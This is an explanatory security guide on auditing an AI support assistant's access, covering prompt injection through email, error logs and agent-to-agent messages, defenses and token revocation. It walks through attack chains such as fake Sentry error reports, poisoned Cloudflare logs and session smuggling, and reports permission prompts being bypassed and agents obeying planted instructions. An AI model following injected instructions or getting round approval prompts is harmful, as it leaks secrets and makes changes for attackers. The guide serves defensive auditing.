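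But isolation doesn't protect the account the agent needs for its work, and a mailbox often gives access to other accounts. Zenity got Claude's extension to wait for one-time codes to arrive by email and use them to log in to accounts with multi-factor authentication. A profile that contains only a mailbox may therefore give access to every service that sends login codes there.

Isolating the logins also doesn't clear what the model has already read. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents that had learned something private on one website would reveal it through their choices on another, for example by selecting an option that only members of a certain group would choose. In 9,760 sessions across six models, agents carrying private information revealed it 61.1% of the time, despite an instruction not to. Staff who move an agent to unrelated work should therefore give it a new conversation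 as well as a separate profile.

Asking for a new login before a sensitive action helps only if the agent can't supply the proof itself. A security key that the employee has to touch meets that condition, but an emailed code doesn't, and a password manager may not. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, and Zenity used Comet to open the vault and take passwords from it. Even with a good login check, the agent can use the new session as soon as the employee has logged in. For the most sensitive changes, the service should therefore ask the employee to approve the specific change on a separate device.

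Permission prompts in the browser agent are a weaker substitute. In *Open Sesame!*, aicentral reports that after Anthropic added prompts to its extension in May 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX bypassed them within three hours by switching the extension to a mode that acts without asking. *SPIDES* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach that tracks where information came from and asks the user to approve any action that would let untrusted text control something important or send private data to the wrong place.

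An auditor needs no hostile text to measure what access a browser agent inherits. The auditor gives the agent a test employee's profile, set up like a real one. The auditor then asks the agent to open each service that support staff use and notes which ones let it in without a login. Next, the auditor asks the agent to forward all the test mailbox's mail to a second test address, and doesn't touch the computer or phone while the agent works. If the agent succeeds, the mailbox service doesn't require any proof that only the employee could give before it forwards the mail.

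## Checking how far the agent trusts what a service sends back

When the support assistant fetches an email, the login confirms that the message came from the company's mailbox service, but not who wrote it. Mailboxes, ticket systems and error monitors are designed to pass on text from strangers. If that text contains an instruction and the model follows it, the assistant makes the resulting call with its own valid token. A company can therefore pass every test of its logins, tokens and sessions and still be vulnerable to this attack.

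Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025. As Kolhe recounts, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot send out data from SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot already had access to the files.

### Fake error reports

Sentry collects error reports from visitors' browsers, so a website that uses it contains a public key with which anyone can submit a report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use that key to reach a developer's computer:

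1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and submits an invented error. Its text includes a "resolution" with a command to run, laid out like Sentry's own advice.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the company's unresolved errors.
3. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, using access that the developer has already given it.
4. The agent runs the command with the developer's permissions, which can put cloud keys and private code within the attacker's reach.

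Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that in Tenet's tests the command ran a harmless package the researchers had published. Tenet found 2,388 organizations with usable keys and reports that more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. The number of organizations is a weak measure of risk, because websites expose these keys by design and the attack works only where someone has also connected an agent to Sentry.

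News reports repeat a success rate of 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, but it isn't clear what that is a share of. The Hacker News (2026) gives it for tests against more than 100 organizations, which would mean about 85 successes if the number was close to 100. But Tenet counted more than 100 agents that acted, which would take at least 118 tests at that rate. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the figure to controlled tests, so it may come from separate laboratory trials. An auditor can't apply the rate to another company's agent, because the result depends on the model and its settings. Cursor, for example, asks the user by default to approve each MCP tool call, but lets users approve chosen tools in advance.

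Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, 2026. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible," and added a filter that blocks one specific string. Sentry has a point, since a service that accepts reports from any browser can't reliably distinguish real errors from invented ones. But Sentry could still keep a stranger's text visibly separate from its own advice, so that one couldn't be mistaken for the other.

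In August, Tenet showed that the same method works with Cloudflare, whose firewall logs part of each suspicious request it blocks. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the attacker writes an instruction in that part. When someone asked an agent to review the log, the agent changed the company's domain settings so that web traffic and email could go to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and nearly 100%.

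Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That is roughly the share that uses Cloudflare or Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. Tenet itself identified 48 organizations whose Cloudflare setup might be open to the attack.

The August work also included an attack through Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer read a planted error and presented the fake fix as its own finding, and Cursor then ran the attacker's command. An auditor therefore can't assume a reply is safe just because the service's own software wrote it. Tenet says the three companies fixed what they could but acknowledge that they can't close the general route from their side.

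### Extra messages between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack on A2A conversations called agent session smuggling. In the attack, a user's agent sends a request to a remote agent, which sends extra messages before answering. The user's agent treats these messages as part of the task, and the user normally sees only the final answer.

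Unit 42 built a financial assistant and a malicious research assistant, and reports one run each of two attacks. In both, the financial assistant asked the research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant replied with innocent-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant's extra messages led to the unauthorized purchase of ten shares that Kolhe describes.

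This attacker needs more than Tenet's did, because they have to run an agent and get the victim's agent to connect to it. For the second attack, Unit 42 also assumed that the attacker knew which tools the financial assistant had. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique outside its own tests, and one run of each attack isn't enough to establish a success rate. Vendors also had nothing to patch, since the technique doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A.

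Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls every agent, as with the support assistant and its reporting agent. It also considers MCP servers less suited to the attack, because they usually handle each call separately and don't contain a model. Seer shows, however, that an MCP server can have a model behind it. The reporting agent could do harm in the same way without being malicious, if it read an instruction in a customer record and included it in a summary.

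### Who can write, and what the agent can do next

For each connection, the auditor lists everyone who can put text where the agent will read it and everything the agent may do afterwards. Suppose that the support company's customers can edit their own details on its website, including a delivery note. The list for the assistant would look like this:

| What the assistant reads | Who can write it | What the assistant may do next |
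|---|---|---|
| Email in the support mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Search and send mail, look up and edit customers |
| Customer details and delivery notes | The customer, and staff who paste in text from emails | The same |
| Summaries from the reporting agent | Anyone whose text that agent has read | The same |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of the MCP server | The same |

The last column is the same in every row because the model has all its tools available whatever it is reading, and this is the weakness to fix. The mailbox is the most exposed connection, since a stranger can write to it and receive mail from it. An attacker could send a single email telling the assistant to look up customers and send the results back.

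The database is easier to overlook because it appears to hold the company's own data. An instruction in a customer's delivery note could stay there for months until an employee asks about that customer. It would then reach the model through a tool that everyone regards as internal.

The list should include outputs that people don't usually think of as actions. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security describes planting text in a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The coding agent in Anthropic's own repository took commands from the text, got approval to run them and posted the output, which revealed secrets. Each step looked acceptable on its own. Anthropic patched each problem, but Meged kept finding new ways to get the secrets out. The support assistant's replies to customers are similar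 outputs.

### The marker test

A marker is a harmless instruction to make a call that nobody would otherwise make. For the support company, it could be an instruction in a test email for the assistant to look up test customer 9001, who appears nowhere else in the conversation. The auditor uses a test copy of the system and a test employee who has permission to edit customer records.

1. Ask the assistant directly to look up customer 9001, and confirm that the call appears in the MCP server's log.
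2. In a new conversation, ask for a summary of a test mailbox that contains only ordinary messages. The log should show no lookup.
3. Add the email with the marker and ask for the summary again in another new conversation.
4. Check the log for the lookup. The assistant's answer isn't enough, because an assistant can make a call without mentioning it.
5. Repeat the test with a marker that changes the test customer's address, and with one that sends a message to a second test mailbox.
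6. Put each marker in a test customer's delivery note and ask the assistant about that customer.

| What the log shows | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| No call | The model ignored this marker this time |
| A call that the server refused | A check outside the model worked |
| A call waiting for approval | The outcome depends on what the employee sees and decides |
| A completed call | The route is open |

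The first result is the weakest. If the assistant ignores a marker 20 times in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because an attack with that rate would fail 20 times running about once in 20 tries:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts, and it would still apply to only one wording. When the model ignores a marker, the auditor should therefore send the same tool call straight to the MCP server with the test employee's token. This shows what would have happened if the model had followed the marker. At the support company, the change of address would go through because the employee is allowed to edit customer records and the server can't detect that an email prompted the call.

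The auditor should also use a marker to test each setting that is supposed to block something. Meged found that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, didn't enforce a restriction its operator had configured. Google gave the issue the highest possible severity score in its advisory.

The employee's request matters as much as the marker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted test requests by how much they left to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let that text determine the agent's actions, as in "do everything on my to-do list." The rates for the two more precise kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. The auditor should therefore test "deal with today's mail" as well as "summarize today's mail."

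Some attacks change a fact without changing the task, so the auditor needs a different marker to detect them. The auditor first adds an email from a different sender that gives another address and is newer than any from the test customer. The auditor then asks the assistant to update the customer's address from the customer's latest email. If the assistant saves the planted address, the attack has worked without any unexpected tool call.

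### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Model developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, which costs the support company nothing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. The hundred-attempt rate still matters to the support company because anyone can send a hundred emails to its support address.

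Telling the model to distrust what it reads is not enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that agents in Tenet's tests ran the planted command even when they were instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Filters remove anything in incoming text that looks like an instruction. They do well against attacks that researchers wrote in advance, but attackers can change their wording. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite each attack up to six times, giving it only the success rates of earlier versions. The table shows results for three defenses with GPT-4o-mini. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

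| Defense | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of rewritten attacks | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan made from the user's request, and filters text | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, but a newer one isn't always safer. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded less often against PIGuard (4.6%) but more often against DRIFT (9.0%). The increase in success rate from fixed to rewritten attacks is more useful to an auditor than the exact rates, because it shows that most of the risk may not appear in a filter's published score. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a study in which stronger attackers broke twelve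 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Those attackers knew how the defenses worked and had far more resources than a typical stranger with an email account, so their result is closer to a worst case.

Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem with SQL injection, in which a website treats a visitor's text as part of a database command. Developers solved that by setting the command's structure before adding the visitor's text. Ordinary language has no such structure, so the researchers argue that the protection must be outside the model.

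### Separating reading from acting

CaMeL, a system from 2025, puts this idea into practice. It plans the steps from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence them. Ordinary code then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before a tool uses it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of test tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Ma and colleagues found it the most effective defense overall, but on four of their five models it reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defense did.

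That loss would matter at the support company. "Change customer 4,012's address to the one in this email" can be planned in advance, but not "deal with today's mail", because the emails determine the steps. A simpler way to separate the two jobs is to use one agent that can only read mail and a second that edits customer records and never sees an email. The first should pass on only fixed fields that ordinary code can check, such as a customer number and a postcode. A written summary can carry an instruction to the second agent, as one did from Seer to Cursor.

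### Limiting tools and tokens to the task

Progent, another system from 2025, checks every tool call against rules for the current task. A language model writes the rules, and ordinary code enforces them. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model and measured a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, although they tried only one such design. Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. Of the defenses with published figures here, it offers the best balance between protection and lost usefulness.

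Limits on tools mostly stop attacks that make the agent do something unexpected. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that interfere with the user's own task, for example by changing a value the agent relies on. A defense that restricted tools still let 15.4% of attacks succeed, compared with 17.0% with no defense. Detecting and removing suspicious text worked better, though 9.5% of attacks that falsified the agent's observations still succeeded, compared with 2.4% of those that gave it a new goal.

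A limit in the token is stronger than one in the agent's software, because the service enforces it even if the agent ignores its own rules. While the assistant summarizes mail, it could hold a read-only token. To edit a customer's record, it could get a token that covers only the customer the employee named, so a hostile email could damage at most that record. The support company's shared database token can't be limited this way, so the MCP server has to apply the same restriction until the company replaces the token.

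Tenet recommends blocking outbound network access by default and says that this alone would stop the malicious download and the leak. That weakens its title's claim that nothing catches the attack. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also treats such blocking as mandatory for coding agents. The block must also cover public package libraries, because Tenet's test package came from one.

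Email is the main channel through which data could leave the support assistant. It would be safer for the assistant to draft replies and for employees to send them, but employees would have to read each draft for information that the customer shouldn't receive. Letting the assistant reply only within existing conversations wouldn't help, because the attacker started the conversation.

### Asking a person to confirm

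Asking a person to confirm the action is the best fix for a changed value, since they may notice a wrong address when the software can't. But NVIDIA warns that people who have to approve many actions start approving them without looking. It also rejects letting one approval cover later actions of the same kind, so each risky action needs its own. If each of the 40 employees answered 30 prompts a day, they would make 1,200 decisions in total, and few would get much attention. The company should ask for confirmation only when an action could do serious harm, such as changing the email address a customer uses to recover an account.

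The confirmation prompt also has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. Unit 42 recommends showing it in a fixed part of the application or in a separate notification. Ordinary code should fill in the exact values from the tool call, the old values and the source of the new ones. A prompt that reads only "Update the customer's details?" would look the same for a genuine change and a false one.

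The argument for confirmation is based more on experience and reasoning than on measured attack rates, but the support company can collect its own figures. Once staff know that such tests take place, the auditor can put a few wrong addresses into confirmations for test customers and count how many employees approve them. If most do, the company needs fewer or clearer prompts, and shouldn't count confirmation as a working defense until the result improves.

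## Checking how long access lasts and whether it can be withdrawn

When an employee leaves, or an audit shows that a hostile email can steer the assistant, the support company needs to withdraw access quickly. In OAuth, access ends when a token expires or somebody revokes it, and neither happens automatically when a task finishes, an employee leaves or the company stops trusting the assistant. Watson points out in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (2026) that the standard sets no maximum lifetime for refresh tokens and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Watson's draft would let servers tell clients when their access will end.

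### What a password change does

An employee who suspects a break-in will usually change their password. This stops anyone from logging in with the old one, but a program with a refresh token doesn't use the password. The token stands for a permission the employee gave earlier, and the authorization server decides whether a new password cancels it. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change or logout, but don't require it.

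Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* lists what its own login service does:

| Event | Program on a user's device that logged in with a password | Program on a server with its own secret |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the password | Token revoked | Token still works |
| An administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Token revoked | Token still works |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Token revoked | Token revoked |
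| Single sign-out | Token still works | Token still works |
| An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | Token revoked | Token revoked |

An MCP server that reads Microsoft mailboxes belongs in the last column, so it keeps its access when an employee changes their password. An administrator's password reset may or may not end that access, depending on which Microsoft website the administrator used.

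Whether changing a Google password cancels a token depends on what the token permits. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, the change cancels access and refresh tokens that cover mail. Programs built on Google's Apps Script keep their access, and a mail connection that is already open can continue until its access token expires, usually after an hour. A token that covers only a calendar stays valid, as Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid when changing* explains. An employee who sees the assistant lose access to the mailbox could easily conclude that it has lost access to the calendar too.

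When a company chains login systems together, changing a password in one may not end access through another. A forum answer to adam.bate's *Is it possible to revoke refresh token when user changes password* confirms that Auth0, a login service, gets no notice when a user changes their password at Microsoft, so the company has to revoke the tokens at Auth0 separately.

### Why a revoked login can still work

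Revoking a refresh token stops the program from getting new access tokens, but may leave the current one working. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), on the security company ERNW's blog Insinuator, explains that this depends on the token's format. A service that has to look up the token at the authorization server can detect that it has been revoked. If the token is signed, the service can check it without contacting the server, so it doesn't detect the revocation.

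Microsoft's Entra ID issues signed access tokens. If an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an attacker who already has an access token may be able to use it for up to 90 more minutes. At the support company, the limit would be 60 minutes.

A service can close this gap by also checking signed tokens with the authorization server, a process OAuth calls introspection. Microsoft doesn't offer this because it considers an extra request for every call too much overhead. That objection is reasonable for a company of Microsoft's size but weak for the support company. If 40 employees each caused 50 tool calls an hour, the MCP server would send 2,000 requests an hour, or about one every two seconds. If the company's authorization server supports introspection, the MCP server could also check tokens only before running a tool that changes something.

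### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its customers connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift stored the tokens. Its owner posted updates on the break-in at Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and Google's investigators described it in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Together they give this sequence:

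1. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub and downloaded code.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
3. From August 8 to 18, the attacker used these tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce systems.
4. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

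The campaign affected more than 700 organizations, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* (2025).

The revocation on August 20 did not cover everything the attacker had taken. On August 9, the attacker had used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google confirmed this and revoked those tokens only on August 28, 19 days later. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and Salesloft had to ask them to cancel these keys themselves at each service.

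Salesloft doesn't give the tokens' lifetimes, but the attacker had working access to Salesforce for at least ten days. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reports that the attacker could list every type of record in its Salesforce system and export the text of its support cases. The attacker first logged in on August 12 and exported the text on August 17. The export took just over three minutes, so even a five-minute access token would have lasted long enough. A shorter token lifetime might have interrupted the five days of preparation, but only if the attacker couldn't renew the token.

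Cloudflare learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on August 23, six days after the export. The connection relied on the false assumption that whoever presented Drift's token was Drift. Salesforce customers could have checked this easily, because genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses and the attacker used others, including addresses of the anonymity network Tor. Cloudflare now recommends limiting such connections by address, which would have blocked the requests that investigators saw. However, an attacker inside Drift's own cloud environment might have been able to send them from there.

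Ending Drift's access didn't end the risk, because the stolen support cases contained other credentials. Cloudflare searched the cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers can paste into a case when they ask for help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. An auditor should therefore ask what other credentials a thief could read with each token, since those would also need to be withdrawn.

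### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Context.ai, a company that makes software for AI agents, released an office product for consumers in June 2025. Users could let the product's agents act in their other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the environment and the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached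 internal systems. The attacker could then read settings that Vercel's customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. These can include database passwords and API keys.

Closing the product did not cancel its tokens, because Google had issued them and a copy could work from any computer. Context.ai needed to revoke them at Google as well as close its own environment. Neither company says how long the token was valid or when the attacker first used it at Vercel, so revoking every token in March might have prevented the break-in or only shortened it.

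Narrower permissions would have helped regardless of the date. Context.ai also points to Vercel's Google settings, which appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to an outside program. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but its point is sound because a company can require an administrator to approve new programs. Vercel would not have been on Context.ai's list of business customers, because one employee had made the connection alone. Vercel could have found the connection only by searching its own Google accounts for connected programs.

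Vercel warns its customers that deleting a project doesn't make its stored passwords safe, because they still work at the services they belong to. Customers have to replace the passwords before deleting the project.

### The METR key, March 2026

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server, using a web application that AI had largely written. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled it, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and received it. The attacker also installed their own login key so they could get back into the server later.

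Over three weeks, the attacker used the API key for model usage that would have cost about $600,000. The developer of the models had given METR free credits, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it. METR also often saw heavy usage and odd error messages during its tests, and not everyone at METR could see on its dashboard which requests the developer had refused for exceeding a limit. METR eventually realized that the increase in usage didn't come from any of its evaluations, and traced it to the researcher's server.

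METR doesn't say whether the key had an expiry date, but it worked for the full three weeks. At the time, nobody could put a spending limit on keys of this kind. The key gave access only to public models, not to the unreleased ones that METR also tests, and this restriction prevented a much worse incident.

The theft cost about $29,000 a day on average. A key that expired after 24 hours would have limited the loss to roughly that amount, unless the researcher's server automatically received a new key, which the attacker could have logged in and copied. A daily spending alert doesn't have this weakness. METR has since added alerts where it can and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials.

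In all three cases the attacker took working credentials from storage, so stronger login pages at Salesforce or Google would not have helped. The owners also learned of the misuse late, and Cloudflare and Context.ai learned of it at least partly from someone else. An auditor shouldn't count on a company noticing a theft before the stolen token expires.

### How long a thief could use the support company's tokens

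A stolen access token works for at most 60 minutes, but a stolen refresh token can produce new access tokens for up to 90 days, and the last of these can work for almost an hour longer. If the program runs on a server, the thief normally also needs the program's client secret to use the refresh token, but someone who has broken into the server can often take both.

Rotation with reuse detection shortens this considerably while the employee is at work. Suppose the assistant refreshes its tokens at 10:00 and a thief copies the new refresh token at 10:05:

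1. At 10:10, the thief presents the copy. The server cancels it and gives the thief a new refresh token and a new access token.
2. At 10:59, the thief refreshes again and receives an access token that is valid until 11:59.
3. At 11:00, the assistant presents the token it has had since 10:00. The server has already canceled that token, so it revokes the thief's newest refresh token.
4. The thief's last access token works until 11:59.

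The thief has access for less than two hours. If the assistant had refreshed first, the thief would have triggered the alert by trying the stolen copy, without getting a new token. The employee has to log in again in either case, because the server has no way to distinguish the thief from the assistant.

A service can detect a stolen refresh token by its reuse only if the assistant presents its own copy after the thief has used the other. If the assistant is idle from the time the employee stops work at 17:00 on Friday until 9:00 on Monday, the thief can keep refreshing for 64 hours before the service sees the second copy. If the employee has left the company and nobody has revoked the token, the assistant never presents its copy, so this check doesn't detect the theft.

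| What the thief copies | Conditions | Longest use |
|---|---|---|
| An access token | Any | 60 minutes |
| An employee's refresh token | No reuse detection | About 2,161 hours |
| An employee's refresh token | Reuse detection, assistant in use | Just under 2 hours |
| An employee's refresh token | Reuse detection, theft on Friday evening | About 65 hours |
| An employee's refresh token | Reuse detection, employee left after 10 days | About 1,921 hours |
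| The shared database refresh token | No reuse detection, each refresh starts a new 90 days | Until somebody revokes it |

The last row shows why an auditor has to ask when the 90 days begin. Watson's draft separates two limits that people often confuse: how long a client may keep a refresh token without using it, and how long the user's permission lasts. In one of Watson's examples, the client must refresh at least every seven days, but the permission ends after ten days however often the client refreshes. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend expiry after inactivity, which gets rid of forgotten tokens, but only a limit on the permission itself stops a thief who refreshes every hour.

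Many services don't offer reuse detection. Microsoft issues a new refresh token each time but leaves the old one valid and asks developers to delete it securely. Rotation can also interrupt legitimate clients. If a network fault loses the reply containing the new token, the client has only the old one, so its next attempt looks like theft. An agent working overnight would then stop, because nobody would be there to log in again. *Refresh token clause readability*, a discussion in the OpenID Foundation's group for high-security OAuth, covers whether to forbid servers from rotating refresh tokens. One objection was that operators sometimes need to replace tokens for practical reasons. A ban makes more sense for clients that have to prove possession of a key, because a copied refresh token is then of little use to a thief.

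### Tokens that work only with a key

Two common methods make a token useless to someone who has copied only the token.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client creates a private key and a matching public key. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the access token. For every request, the client signs a short message with its private key. The message contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the hash in the token.

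With mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate and proves that it has the private key while setting up the encrypted connection. The token contains a hash of that certificate, and the service checks that the two match. Mutual TLS needs no extra message in each request, but the company has to issue certificates, and any proxy that handles the encryption has to pass on the certificate's details reliably.

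Both methods protect a token that leaks into a log or debug trace, or that reaches a dishonest server. If somebody copies a DPoP message along with the token, the message works only briefly and only for the same HTTP method and address, and a service that remembers message identifiers can refuse a repeat. Neither method restrains an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email, because the genuine client signs the resulting request too.

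Binding tokens to a private key would have helped less in the Drift case than it might seem, because Drift was the rightful holder of its customers' tokens and so would also have held the keys. If it had kept both in the same cloud environment, the attacker could have taken both. A vendor can keep a private key in hardware or in a separate signing service that never reveals it, but an intruder in the vendor's systems could still have requests signed there. This still protects better than an ordinary token, because the intruder loses access once the vendor removes them, whereas the people who took the tokens from Context.ai could keep using them after the environment was gone. With DPoP, the service should also require each signed message to include a value it has just issued. Otherwise an intruder could prepare messages with future dates and use them later.

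The protection also has to be compulsory. Microsoft has its own way to tie tokens to a device, called Token Protection. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the study behind the blog post, found that an attacker could partly bypass the recommended configuration by misreporting the device type or using the web version of a program. To test for this, an auditor copies a test account's token, but not the key, to a second computer and calls the service from there. The auditor then asks the authorization server for an ordinary bearer token for the same account. If the server issues one, a thief with the refresh token may be able to get one too.

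### Revocation signals between services

Alternatively, the authorization server can send services a message when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes these messages, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers changes to a user's login. For example, when an administrator disables an account, the authorization server notifies the mailbox service, which then refuses the account's token even though it hasn't expired.

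Microsoft's version, Continuous Access Evaluation, has been generally available since January 2022. Microsoft lists five events that trigger a message:

- An administrator deletes or disables the account.
- Someone changes or resets the password.
- Someone switches on multi-factor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

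Insinuator describes how ERNW tested which of Microsoft's own services support continuous evaluation. The researchers requested a token for every service they could find, adding a field that asks for continuous evaluation, and checked whether the token they received confirmed it. Of the 740 tokens they could read, 33 (4.5%) did. Coverage for an ordinary office is better than that share suggests, because the 33 include the services for email, shared files and chat, while the 740 include many services that few companies use directly. But Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys, showed no sign of support.

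The researchers then measured how quickly four services reacted. They triggered each event three times and called the service every 10 seconds until it rejected the call.

| Service | Usual delay before refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |

Three measurements are too few for a precise average, but they are enough to show that the delay varies. A delay of five minutes is much better than one of 90, but it would still have been too slow to stop an export like the one at Cloudflare once it had started.

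The scheme has two weaknesses that matter more than the delay. First, the client decides for each request whether to ask for a token with continuous evaluation, and some of Microsoft's own programs often don't. A thief with a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can therefore ask for an ordinary token, which these signals may not cancel. Second, Microsoft allows tokens with continuous evaluation to last up to 28 hours, on the theory that it can cancel them at any time. ERNW saw this longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 services. An administrator can return the lifetime to between 60 and 90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency in the access policy.

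As of September 2026, Microsoft had no public way for other companies' services to join its continuous evaluation system. If the support company's mailboxes were at Microsoft, its MCP server could request mailbox tokens with continuous evaluation, but it could not receive a message when an employee's account was disabled. It would have to query its own authorization server instead. The list of events also leaves out the removal of a role or a group membership, so an employee who loses a permission but keeps their account may be able to keep using that permission until the token expires.

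### The revocation drill

An auditor can measure how long withdrawal takes in practice by running a drill with two test employees, A and B. A loses access and B keeps it, so that the auditor doesn't mistake a fault or rate limit at a service for a successful revocation.

1. Log in as both employees and copy their access tokens into a small program that makes one harmless read at each service. The program must not be able to refresh them.
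2. Confirm that every call succeeds, then have A's assistant start a long job, such as summarizing 500 test emails.
3. Withdraw A's access and note the time.
4. Call every service every 10 seconds for ten minutes, then once a minute for another 55 minutes. That makes 115 calls per employee at each service, which an outside provider should agree to beforehand.
5. Record when each service first refuses A, and whether it accepts A again later. If a service runs as several copies, one may refuse the token while another still accepts it.
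6. Present A's refresh token once. The authorization server should refuse it.
7. Check whether the long job has stopped.

The auditor repeats the drill for each way access might end: A changes the password, an administrator disables the account, A disconnects the assistant in the mailbox settings, and an administrator removes A's permission to edit customer records. Each event needs a new login and at least three runs, because Microsoft's delays varied so much. After the administrator removes the edit permission, edits should fail but A's other access should continue.

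Here is what to expect when an administrator disables A's account in the support company's own login system:

| Credential | Result to expect | Likely cause of a worse result |
|---|---|---|
| A's refresh token for the MCP server | The authorization server refuses it at once | Disabling an account doesn't revoke its tokens |
| A's access token for the MCP server | The MCP server refuses it within 60 minutes | The server doesn't check the expiry time |
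| A's mailbox tokens, which the MCP server stores | They stop working within 60 minutes | The mailbox provider has its own authorization server, and nobody told it |
| The shared database token | It keeps working | It never depended on A |
| The team leader's static key | It keeps working | It has no expiry date and no link to A |

The third row is easy to miss. After the MCP server starts refusing A's own token, it still has a refresh token for the mailbox, which would work for anyone who broke into the server. The withdrawal looks complete because A can no longer reach the mailbox through the assistant, so the auditor has to call the mailbox service directly with the stored token to check whether it still works.

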